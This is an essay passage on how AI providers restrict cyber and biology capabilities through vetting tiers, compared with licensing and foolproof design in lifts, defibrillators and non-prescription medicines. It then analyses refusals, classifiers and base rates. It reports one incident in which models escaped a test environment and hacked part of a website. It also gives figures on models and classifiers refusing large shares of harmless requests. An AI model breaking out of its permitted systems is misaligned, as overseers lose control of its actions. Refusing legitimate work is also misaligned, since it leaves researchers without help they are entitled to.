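AI companies have taken the less drastic route of selling nearly everyone the same model with some of its abilities locked. They have gone furthest with this in cybersecurity, where honest and criminal requests can look identical. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, it pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to break in. A filter strict enough to stop attackers also gets in the way of defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

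OpenAI relaxed the filter for people it had vetted. In April it added tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. At the time, Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how a user's approval affected the models' responses as of May. A user asks for code that exploits a known weakness in web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a safer alternative, such as a program that checks whether a website has the weakness. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger checks, runs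 the exploit against the live website.

In August OpenAI split the programme, by then part of a product called Daybreak, into two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login. The specialised model available through Red carried out 95.0% of them. The general model carried out 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue approval. Blue therefore made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests, but it helps with more routine defence, such as analysing malicious software.

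Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access and moved to three in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels, and the table compares them with OpenAI's levels in late 2026.

| Access level | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on some models |
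| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same, with a separate approval | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; specialised hacking models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo identification or business registration, security work, account security | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of the team's work and stricter security | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
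| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them |

People without approval can still use the ordinary models to review code for weaknesses and fix known ones. Some requests are off limits at every level of access. Anthropic, for example, bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data even for customers it has vetted.

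Both companies also require stronger protection for approved accounts, since attackers have reason to steal an account that can be used to write exploits. In September, OpenAI began requiring individuals to use a physical security key. It added further identity and account checks when it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers in November, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

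The recent changes have been less favorable to individuals. They cannot apply to OpenAI for Red, and Blue on its own no longer reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher who has passed OpenAI's checks therefore faces the same safeguards on those models as someone who has not.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme for biology, but only for organisations. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation must put someone in charge of watching for misuse by insiders and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if its access is used in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim over that use. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund.

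### A permit rather than a pilot's licence

Applicants to these programmes answer much the same questions as a buyer must answer before a chemical supplier ships a poison. Approval is closer to a permit for controlled goods than to a pilot's licence. None of the programmes includes an exam, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic watches applicants use the model to judge whether they can use it safely without supervision.

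Anthropic comes closest to licensing users. An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access can submit its members' professional certificates in offensive security, and a small testing firm without other credentials must have at least two certified testers. But the in-house team can offer conference talks or a redacted test report instead, which suggests that Anthropic mainly wants proof that the team does the work it describes. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's "cybersecurity capabilities". A certificate shows that its holder can break into a computer system with permission, but not that they can supervise an AI agent doing so.

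The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, makes the resemblance to controlled goods explicit in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework models its user checks on those that companies selling made-to-order DNA carry out on their customers. It covers AI systems trained on biological data, for instance to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. A tool that helps design vaccines might also help someone make a virus more harmful.

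One proposal sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a level 1 tool, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. To download a level 2 tool, users would have to show a link to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, they would also need a reason for wanting the tool and some evidence that they belong to the scientific community. The developer would confirm their identity through a call or an official document. Level 4 might include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. Its users would also need a specific project, which the developer could verify from funding documents or with a colleague.

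If the developer keeps the tool on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet, the checks drop by one level, because the developer can watch for suspicious requests and keep the safeguards in place. A level 2 tool would then be open to everyone. This widens access while reducing risk, and it gives developers a reason not to hand out copies. From level 3 upwards, users should also complete a training module "if available". The module would teach them to protect the tool from misuse, so even this requirement doesn't really test whether they can use the tool well.

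To prevent deliberate misuse, it seems right to vet people for their purpose rather than their skill, since skill makes a malicious person more dangerous. Vetting will still let some bad people through, and a small error rate matters more as a company approves more people.

Vetting does much less to prevent accidents, because an honest expert can still point an agent at the wrong system. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The people running that test were presumably as well qualified as any licence could require. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded by training GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident so that the model would stay within the systems it had permission to access.

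### Who gets left out

People at famous institutions can prove their legitimacy most easily. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for researchers at newer or poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted human review of applications instead of an automatic check. The framework accepts a reasonable explanation from someone without the usual credentials. But human review costs money, and a university laboratory that releases a free tool may have nobody to do it. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that would check users for many developers, with funders paying for the computing.

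AI companies can afford to subsidise access to their models. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, reports that OpenAI is doing so for teams that protect water systems, power grids and local governments, though with a "six-month clock". Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Subsidies help a town that can't afford the model, but they don't help a competent researcher who is kept out of the higher access levels because the rules treat them as an individual.

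### What vetting costs in privacy

To detect misuse by a vetted user, a provider has to keep records of what that user does. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data, and it plans to let some organisations store the data on systems they control. OpenAI drew criticism in late October when it told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share data. Some feared they would be training a competitor. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

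Governments could require identity checks much more widely. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) discusses proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers, as banks do. Ansari explains that these are harder to apply to everyday use than to the training of large models, which involves a few big, identifiable customers. Everyday use involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and monitoring each one intrudes much further on privacy. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also said that some biologists may not want to identify themselves in case their research makes them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

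The best reply to the privacy objection is to keep the checks narrow, so that someone who wants help writing exploits gives up some privacy but everyone else can still ask about a rash without showing identification. The objection still applies to the AI driver's licence if it covers ordinary chatbots, because it would require a verified identity from everyone who asks a medical question.

### Companies as licensing authorities

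OpenAI and Anthropic now decide who may use some of the most powerful tools in computer security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that is refused access may have to compete with one that has it. Matin said in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but a company that grants access selectively probably can't avoid doing so.

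Applicants also have few protections. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification attempt, and its support staff could not explain the result. It also removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and let them reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. By contrast, steamboat engineers had a right of appeal in 1852, and American pilots can now appeal to a separate agency.

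The companies have a case because they run the models and can see and stop abuse faster than any outside board. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. It publishes its grounds for refusing an organisation, which include doubts about the organisation's identity and the risk that it will pass the capabilities on. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A government licensing office might well be less willing to refuse those customers.

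The United States briefly tried something like government licensing in June 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken two new models offline after the administration barred foreign nationals from using them. Citizenship is a crude guide to what people will do with a model. OpenAI accepted the approval process as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default".

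Moving the decision from a company to a government therefore doesn't make it fair. An outside appeal would probably help more. OpenAI and Anthropic could still decide quickly, and a rejected applicant could ask for a second opinion from someone who neither sells the model nor competes with the applicant.

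## Foolproof design: lifts, defibrillators and medicines sold without a prescription

Licensing and vetting restrict who may use a machine. Foolproof design changes the machine instead, so nobody has to take an examination, show identification or appeal against a refusal.

The best reason to prefer foolproof design to training is that training wears off and trained people leave. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, 2004) reports a trial in which more than 19,000 volunteers at places such as shopping centres and blocks of flats learned to help when someone's heart stopped. Nearly 19% of the volunteers dropped out each year, typically because they changed jobs, and the rest were due for retraining after three to six months. A guard built into a machine needs maintenance, but it works for anyone, including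 a visitor who has never seen the machine before. It also helps experts, who sometimes press the wrong button even though they know the right procedure.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

The international standard ISO 12100 sets out the order in which machinery designers should deal with a hazard, according to *3-step Method*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker Keyence. Designers first try to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself. If some danger remains, they add guards and other protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last.

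A paper shredder usually has all three. The maker gives it a slot too narrow for a finger, adds a switch that cuts the motor when someone lifts the top off the bin, and prints a warning beside the slot. The warning protects only people who read it. (A slot that keeps out an adult's finger may still admit a toddler's, so even the first measure depends on whom the designer had in mind.)

An older edition of the standard (ISO, 2003) explains the order. Safety that comes from the machine's own characteristics is likely to last, whereas experience shows that even well-designed safeguards "may fail or be violated" and that people may not follow instructions. The European Union's machinery regulation, reproduced by Certifico, makes the order compulsory. Manufacturers must apply the principles "in the order given" and allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't design only for people who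 read the manual.

Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer, applied similar thinking to mistakes on assembly lines. At one factory in 1961, workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the switch was incomplete. He first called such methods *baka-yoke*, or foolproofing, but changed the name to *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, after a worker took offence. The new name is also more accurate, since attentive people make mistakes too. Petrol stations use the same idea. The diesel nozzle is too wide for the filler neck of most petrol cars, but a petrol nozzle still fits into many diesel cars, so the design prevents only one of the two possible mistakes.

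Shingo's dish reveals a mistake but doesn't stop anyone from making it. In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the term "forcing function" for a stricter constraint, one that blocks the next step until the user has completed the one before. A microwave oven will not run with its door open. Many cash machines return the card before releasing the money, because people who already have their money tend to leave without the card.

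### How lifts lost their attendants

Lift attendants used to drive the car with a lever, judge when to let go so that it stopped level with the floor, and open and close the doors. The shaft was the main danger. According to Elevator World's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety*, most American buildings still had hand-operated lift doors in the early 1920s. A lock-maker's catalogue from the time pictured a waiting passenger about to fall to his death after opening an unlocked door to see where the car was.

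In 1921 Charles Oakes and John Dickinson, two engineers at the US Bureau of Standards, estimated that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8% of fatal lift accidents. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* explains that no national agency collected lift accident figures in those years, so the two engineers assembled their own. They were also helping to write a safety code and may have favoured interlocks. Still, their estimate suggests that most of the deaths came from a fault that a simple device could detect, at a time when many lifts had an attendant aboard.

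An interlock links a lift's doors to its motor. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria—Automatic elevators*, which covers lifts in mines, describes a system in which the car can't move while any door is open or unlocked, and nobody can inadvertently open a door when the car isn't at a landing. Building codes specified the parts in detail. New York City (1938) defined one as an electrical contact that broke the control circuit whenever the car door was more than an inch and a half from fully closed.

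Two more devices, automatic levelling and push buttons, replaced the rest of the attendant's skill. With automatic levelling, switches in the shaft detected whether the car had stopped a little high or low, and the motor slowly moved it level with the floor. With push buttons, the passenger only had to choose a floor. The controller stored the requests and answered them in a sensible order, regardless of who pressed first.

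Henn (2015) dates the automatic lift to about 1900 and says that people took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it. The industry reassured them with a recorded voice that asked for a floor, a big red stop button and a telephone. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift attendants left office workers with only the stairs, which gave landlords their own reason to switch. The 1921 survey suggests that early passengers had reason to be nervous. A lift without an attendant is only as safe as its interlocks, and many lifts did not yet have good ones.

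### Defibrillators

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. The cause is often ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of beating, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. A shock won't restart a heart with no electrical activity, and it could harm someone whose heart is beating normally. With a manual defibrillator, the operator has to read a trace on a screen to tell these conditions apart.

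An automated external defibrillator (AED) analyses the patient's heart rhythm so that the rescuer doesn't have to. The rescuer switches it on and sticks two pads to the patient's chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, and the software compares features such as the speed, size and regularity of the waves with stored criteria. If the signal matches fibrillation or certain dangerously fast rhythms, the device charges and the rescuer can give a shock. Otherwise the shock button does nothing, and a recorded voice prompts the rescuer to continue CPR, the chest compressions and rescue breaths that keep some blood moving.

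The defibrillator's software errs towards withholding the shock. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 of its decisions during real resuscitations. The software recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock, and correctly withheld one in at least 99.3% of decisions for each kind of rhythm that didn't. The imbalance was greater in *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children, where the software missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly advised one for 3 of 1,515 that didn't. Missing a rhythm that needs a shock can be fatal, although the device normally checks again after about two minutes. A rescuer who can't read a heart trace can't spot either mistake.

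In 1999 Gundry, Comess and colleagues published *Comparison of Naive Sixth-Grade Children With Trained Professionals in the Use of an Automated External Defibrillator*, which tested how much skill the device (AED) still required. They timed 15 children, aged about 11 or 12, who had never learned to use an AED, and 22 ambulance technicians and paramedics in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock and the professionals took 67. Every child put the pads in an acceptable place and stayed clear of the patient during the shock. A 23-second difference is small given that the children had no training, but the study had few participants and used a dummy. It left out most of the fear of a real emergency, and it did not test whether people could tell if a collapsed stranger needed a defibrillator at all.

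Researchers in the public-access trial randomly assigned 993 sites in the United States and Canada to one of two emergency plans. Volunteers at half the sites learned only CPR, while those at the other half also learned to use automated external defibrillators (AEDs) kept on the premises. The sites with AEDs had 30 survivors among 128 confirmed cardiac arrests, against 15 among 107 at the others. The researchers compared the number of survivors rather than the survival rate, because having a defibrillator at the scene makes it more likely that somebody identifies and records an arrest. The sites with AEDs had twice as many survivors, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 3.77 times as many, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to very large.

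Nobody gave an inappropriate shock during the whole trial. The rare adverse events were mostly temporary distress among volunteers and the theft of defibrillators.

The trial's volunteers had all been trained, so it does not show that anyone can use an AED, although it is often cited as proof. The sites with AEDs also recruited more volunteers (23 per site on average, against about 18). Better evidence about untrained people comes from three Chicago airports, which placed defibrillators a brisk walk of 60 to 90 seconds apart. *Public use of automated external defibrillators* (2002) reports that bystanders and staff there revived 11 of 18 people in ventricular fibrillation over two years. In six of the 11 cases the rescuers had no training or experience with the device, though three had medical degrees. Some instruction still helps. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*,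 Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) found that 236 new medical students did better after brief general instructions than before.

In September 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a Philips home defibrillator for sale without a prescription, as recorded in the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2004). ScienceBlog's *FDA Clears Over-the-Counter Sale of Defibrillator* reproduces the FDA's announcement. Philips had to show that lay people could use the device with only its prompts and written instructions. The company tested whether untrained users could set up the defibrillator, place the pads promptly and deliver a shock safely. The user still has to recognise that someone is unresponsive and not breathing properly, and to call an ambulance.

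Even a foolproof defibrillator can't do much for a person who collapses alone. About 80% of sudden cardiac arrests happen at home, according to CBS News, yet only two of the survivors in the public-access trial had collapsed in residential buildings.

### Medicines that buyers choose for themselves

A pill has no sensor, so a company that wants to sell it without a prescription relies mainly on the label. The FDA may require the company to test the label on members of the public before agreeing that it is enough.

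One test checks whether people understand the label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends writing the label for someone with the reading skills of a nine- to eleven-year-old and including poor readers in the study. In a typical question, participants work out how many teaspoons a mother should give her 8-year-old son, who weighs 52 pounds. The company sets a target score in advance for each important message, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its score is above the target. With a target of 85%, for example, a score of 90% passes with 300 participants but fails with 100.

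People can understand a label and still wrongly decide that it doesn't apply to them. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes a second test, in which researchers ask people whether they could take the drug themselves and compare their answers with their medical conditions. For example, low-dose ibuprofen is sold without a prescription in the United States, with a warning about bleeding for people who take blood thinners. Someone taking warfarin, a blood thinner, selects correctly if they read that warning and don't buy the ibuprofen.

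Suppose 1,000 people read a drug's label, and 900 of them could safely take the drug. All 900 choose it, but so do 50 of the 100 who should avoid it. The FDA's guidance suggests three ways to score these answers, and they give very different results.

| What the study measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices among everyone | (900 + 50) / 1,000 | 95% |
| Suitable people among those who chose the drug | 900 / 950 | 94.7% |
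| Correct choices among those who should avoid it | 50 / 100 | 50% |

A company could honestly report the 95% even if half the people the drug would endanger chose it. The FDA expects companies to choose the measure before the study starts and to discuss it with the agency. It also encourages them to recruit extra people who should not take the drug.

Neither test shows what people do with the medicine at home, so some drugs also need a study of actual use. Health Canada's *Guidance on switching from prescription to non-prescription status* lists actual-use studies alongside label comprehension, self-selection and human factors studies. In 2023 the FDA approved two consequential drugs for non-prescription sale with only the label to guide users. They were Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, and Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses.

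For other drugs no label is clear enough, because the decision depends on a blood test or on weighing several risks together. In December 2024 the FDA issued a rule that lets companies sell such drugs without a prescriber if they add a further condition of sale. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) gives the example of an imaginary Drug X, for which every buyer fills in a questionnaire on the company's secure website. The program, not the buyer, calculates a risk score for a serious side effect and determines whether the sale can go ahead. Norman would call this a forcing function, because the buyer can't get the drug without completing the check.

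Many people who commented on the proposed rule wanted a pharmacist to approve each sale, help decide whether the drug was suitable and answer questions. The FDA refused, arguing that if buyers could meet the condition by themselves, a compulsory consultation would only make a safe drug harder to get. It did require companies to report cases in which the condition fails.

The best evidence for such questionnaires comes from a trial of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin. Earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription had failed because regulators feared that people would take them unnecessarily or unsafely, according to the trial's leader, Steven Nissen, in Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024). In the trial, 1,196 people used a web app to check whether they qualified, and clinicians also assessed them. The Cleveland Clinic (2024),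 where Nissen works, reported that 90.7% made the correct initial choice. Among those who went on to six months of treatment, 98.1% used the drug appropriately, and LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by 35.5%.

These results are good, but there are reasons for caution. The 90.7% covers everyone in the trial, so the figure could be worse for people who should have avoided the drug. Only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024), and the share among American adults is probably much higher. The drug's maker, AstraZeneca, paid for the study, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Shows Web App Effective in Determining Access to Statins* (2024). A web form, like a chatbot, can use only what the buyer types, and someone who badly wants the drug may change an answer to get it. By July 2026 the FDA had not approved any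 drug under the new rule, according to its *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024).

### Aircraft that need no pilot's licence

Ultralights are the exception to the strict rules for American pilots. Under Part 103 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone of any age may fly one without a pilot's certificate, a medical certificate or a test. The rules restrict the aircraft instead. A powered ultralight must have only one seat, weigh less than 254 pounds empty (not counting floats and safety devices), carry at most 5 US gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots, about 63 miles an hour. It must also be able to fly as slowly as 24 knots without stalling, which allows gentler landings.

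The rules also allow people to fly only for sport or recreation. Pilots must keep away from towns and open-air crowds, stay out of the busy airspace around larger airports unless air traffic control agrees, fly mainly in daylight and give way to every other aircraft.

These limits reduce the harm an ultralight can do to other people, but they don't make it easy to fly, and a beginner can still stall one and die. A loaded ultralight at its top speed has less than a twentieth of the kinetic energy of a loaded four-seat Cessna at cruising speed, and it is unlikely to be over a crowd when it comes down. The pilot's own safety depends largely on the pilot's good sense. Steamboat owners once made a similar argument about engineers, but it is much easier to accept for an ultralight, which carries no passengers.

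### The conditions for foolproof design

Lifts, defibrillators and non-prescription medicines share features that made it possible to do without a trained operator. Ultralights have only some of them.

| | Purpose | What the user controls | How anyone can tell it is safe | Tests on untrained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Carry people between floors | Floor, doors, stop or alarm | Doors closed, car level with the floor | Mostly decades of public use |
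| Defibrillator | Restore a heart rhythm | Power, pads, shock button | Electrical signal from the heart | Yes, including children |
| Non-prescription medicine | Treat a stated condition | Whether to take it, how much and when | Dose, age, other illnesses and drugs | Yes, including people who read poorly |
| Ultralight | Fly one person for fun | Full flying controls | Weight, speed and location | None required |

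When a product has a single purpose, its designer can list most of what could go wrong. If it also has few commands, the designer can test nearly every combination before it goes on sale. An ultralight has one purpose, but its pilot can combine the controls in too many ways to test, which is probably why regulators settled for limiting the damage.

The hardest condition to meet is that the safe state must be measurable. A switch can register a closed door, and software can detect fibrillation from a few seconds of signal. It also helps if stopping is usually safe. A lift stays where it is when it detects an open door, and a web form blocks the sale after a worrying answer. An airliner can't stop in mid-air when its sensors give conflicting readings, which is one reason airlines still need pilots.

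Tests on untrained people matter because designers are poor judges of what beginners find obvious. The designers of steamboat safety devices wrongly assumed that users would be capable. The FDA's tests are based on the opposite assumption and deliberately include the people most likely to make a mistake.

### What it costs

Foolproof design gives up some usefulness. The statin questionnaire may turn away someone whom a doctor would have treated after a short conversation. An ultralight can't carry a passenger. Lift attendants did things that no interlock does, such as helping a blind visitor find the right office. These losses are often worth accepting, but they fall on particular people, and the designer may never hear from them.

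Users and repairers also bypass guards. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, investigated a death in Houston after someone had wired a lift's controller wrongly and bypassed the door interlock. The car could travel at full speed with its doors open, and it killed a worker who was stepping in. Passengers have no reason to check for such a fault. Other people bypass limits on purpose. Many American owners flew ultralights that were too heavy or had two seats, and in 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration created an easier pilot's certificate partly to bring them within the rules. Guards that annoy people can also be banned. Congress banned compulsory seat-belt interlocks in 1974, after drivers objected strongly to cars that wouldn't start until they buckled up.

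People may also take less care because they feel protected. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist Kip Viscusi studied the child-resistant caps that US law required on aspirin and some other medicines. He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings due to the caps, and suspected that parents had left awkward bottles open or become careless about where they kept them. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), Gregory Rodgers estimated that the packaging had cut the death rate from these drugs among young children by up to 45%. Both could be right, since they studied different medicines and Rodgers counted deaths rather than poisonings. Parents may well have become less careful, but the caps on prescription drugs seem to have prevented more deaths than that carelessness caused.

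## Foolproof design in AI systems that accept any request

A lift's interlock only has to detect whether the doors are closed, but a safeguard on a general-purpose model has to handle whatever people type, from a question about a rash to an instruction to reorganise ten years of files. The safeguards AI companies have built take over some of the operator's jobs by controlling what the model will answer or limiting what an agent can do.

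### Safeguards on answers

The simplest safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer rewards the model during training for declining harmful requests. This works best against people who ask openly for something dangerous, but the model may refuse too much or too little. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models screened 844 records of biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with about 83% of the toxins, but also with about 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused almost nothing. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in cybersecurity, where Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

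A model can also give an unsafe answer to a request that it would correctly identify as risky. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected unsafe answers from 20 models, then showed each model the requests it had answered unsafely and asked only what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had already given the unsafe detail.

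A classifier is a separate program that sorts requests, answers or actions into allowed and blocked, and is meant to catch misuse that the model's own training doesn't prevent. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

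In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. The safeguards affected scientists more. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, they cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker model.

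Classifiers also miss some harmful requests. Anthropic describes Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Classifiers don't prevent misuse of a downloaded open-weight model.

When a user's purpose is unclear, one common cautious default is to answer in general terms and leave out practical detail, so that curious users can learn something without malicious ones getting much help. Uppaal and colleagues used another AI model to grade answers to ambiguous requests, and it rated 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. A general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. When the model first turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead, the unsafe share was 19%. The models may have kept their general answers for the riskiest requests, so these figures don't show that vagueness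 makes an answer less safe. But they suggest that leaving out the steps is not enough to make it safe.

Some defaults also depend on the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT began estimating in January 2026 which accounts probably belong to people under 18. OpenAI applies stricter limits to those accounts on subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods, and trains its models not to engage in romantic role play with these users. These limits address a risk that comes from the user's age and may not be apparent from the request.

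The system can mistake an adult for a teenager, even after years of use, and switch them from the ordinary version to the teenage one. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that they must verify their age to switch back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this may involve an official identity document or a selfie video. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to complain, so this error is harder to find.

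### The argument from unlimited requests

The main objection to these safeguards is that foolproof design worked for lifts because of something that AI lacks. The argument goes like this:

1. A lift accepts a short, closed list of commands, so its designers can make each one safe in advance.
2. A general-purpose model accepts anything a person can put into words, so its designers can't check every request.
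3. The same words can be harmless or harmful, depending on who sends them and why.
4. A fixed rule that looks only at the request must treat identical words identically.
5. Therefore, no fixed rule on requests can allow every harmless one and block every harmful one.

The difficulty comes mostly from the ambiguity of the words. Two people can send the same message for different reasons, and no amount of testing helps with that. If the number of possible requests were the only problem, designers could test a large sample and improve the rule wherever it failed.

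Requests that could have either a harmless or a malicious motive are easy to find. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs questions with both kinds of motive. In one harmless example, a science teacher planning a lesson asks how to start a fire without matches. In biology, beneficial and dangerous work can also overlap. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

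The huge number of possible requests still makes test results hard to rely on. Relins and Birks argue that a finding about a single-purpose system carries over to other places that use it for the same task, whereas a finding about a general-purpose model may not carry over to the next task. Small changes in wording can also alter the result. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models 115 ambiguous requests, each in five different wordings. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely in 53% of cases and all five unsafely in 21%. In 25%, safety depended on the wording, which a foolproof design would not allow. The prompts were AI-written, so real users' requests might give different figures.

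The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than people sometimes claim. Rules on requests can still be useful, since most requests are plainly harmless and some are plainly harmful. The argument also applies only to rules that consider nothing but the request. A provider can use information about the person asking, or limit what happens afterwards.

### An illustration: one malicious request in a million

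This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests and one in a million is malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

There are 1,000 malicious requests, and the classifier flags 990 of them. There are also 999,999,000 innocent requests, and it flags 0.1% of those, or 999,999. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

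990 / (990 + 999,999) = 0.099%

or about one in a thousand. This happens even though the classifier is very accurate, because innocent requests outnumber malicious ones by almost a million to one.

Information about the user can change the result a great deal. Suppose account history identifies a group of users who send only a million of the billion requests but half of the malicious ones. One request in 2,000 from this group is malicious. If the provider blocks only flagged requests from this group, about a third of its blocks will be correct, but it will let through the 500 malicious requests from everyone else.

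Alternatively, the provider could send every flagged request to a second classifier with the same accuracy, and block only those that both flag. If the two make their mistakes independently, about half of the blocks will be correct. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second check helps much less. The last row of the table assumes that the second classifier also flags 10% of the first one's false alarms.

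| What the provider blocks | Malicious requests blocked, of 1,000 | Innocent requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the classifier flags | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| Flagged requests from the higher-risk group only | 495 | About 1,000 | 33% |
| Requests that two independent checks flag | 980 | About 1,000 | 49.5% |
| Requests that two overlapping checks flag | 980 | About 100,000 | 1% |

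Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons use a second check of this kind. A program that needs little compute screens everything by monitoring the model's internal activity, and a classifier that needs more compute examines whatever looks suspicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the system on a month of real traffic. The first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Cunningham and colleagues also found that combining the two kinds of check helped so much because their errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers.

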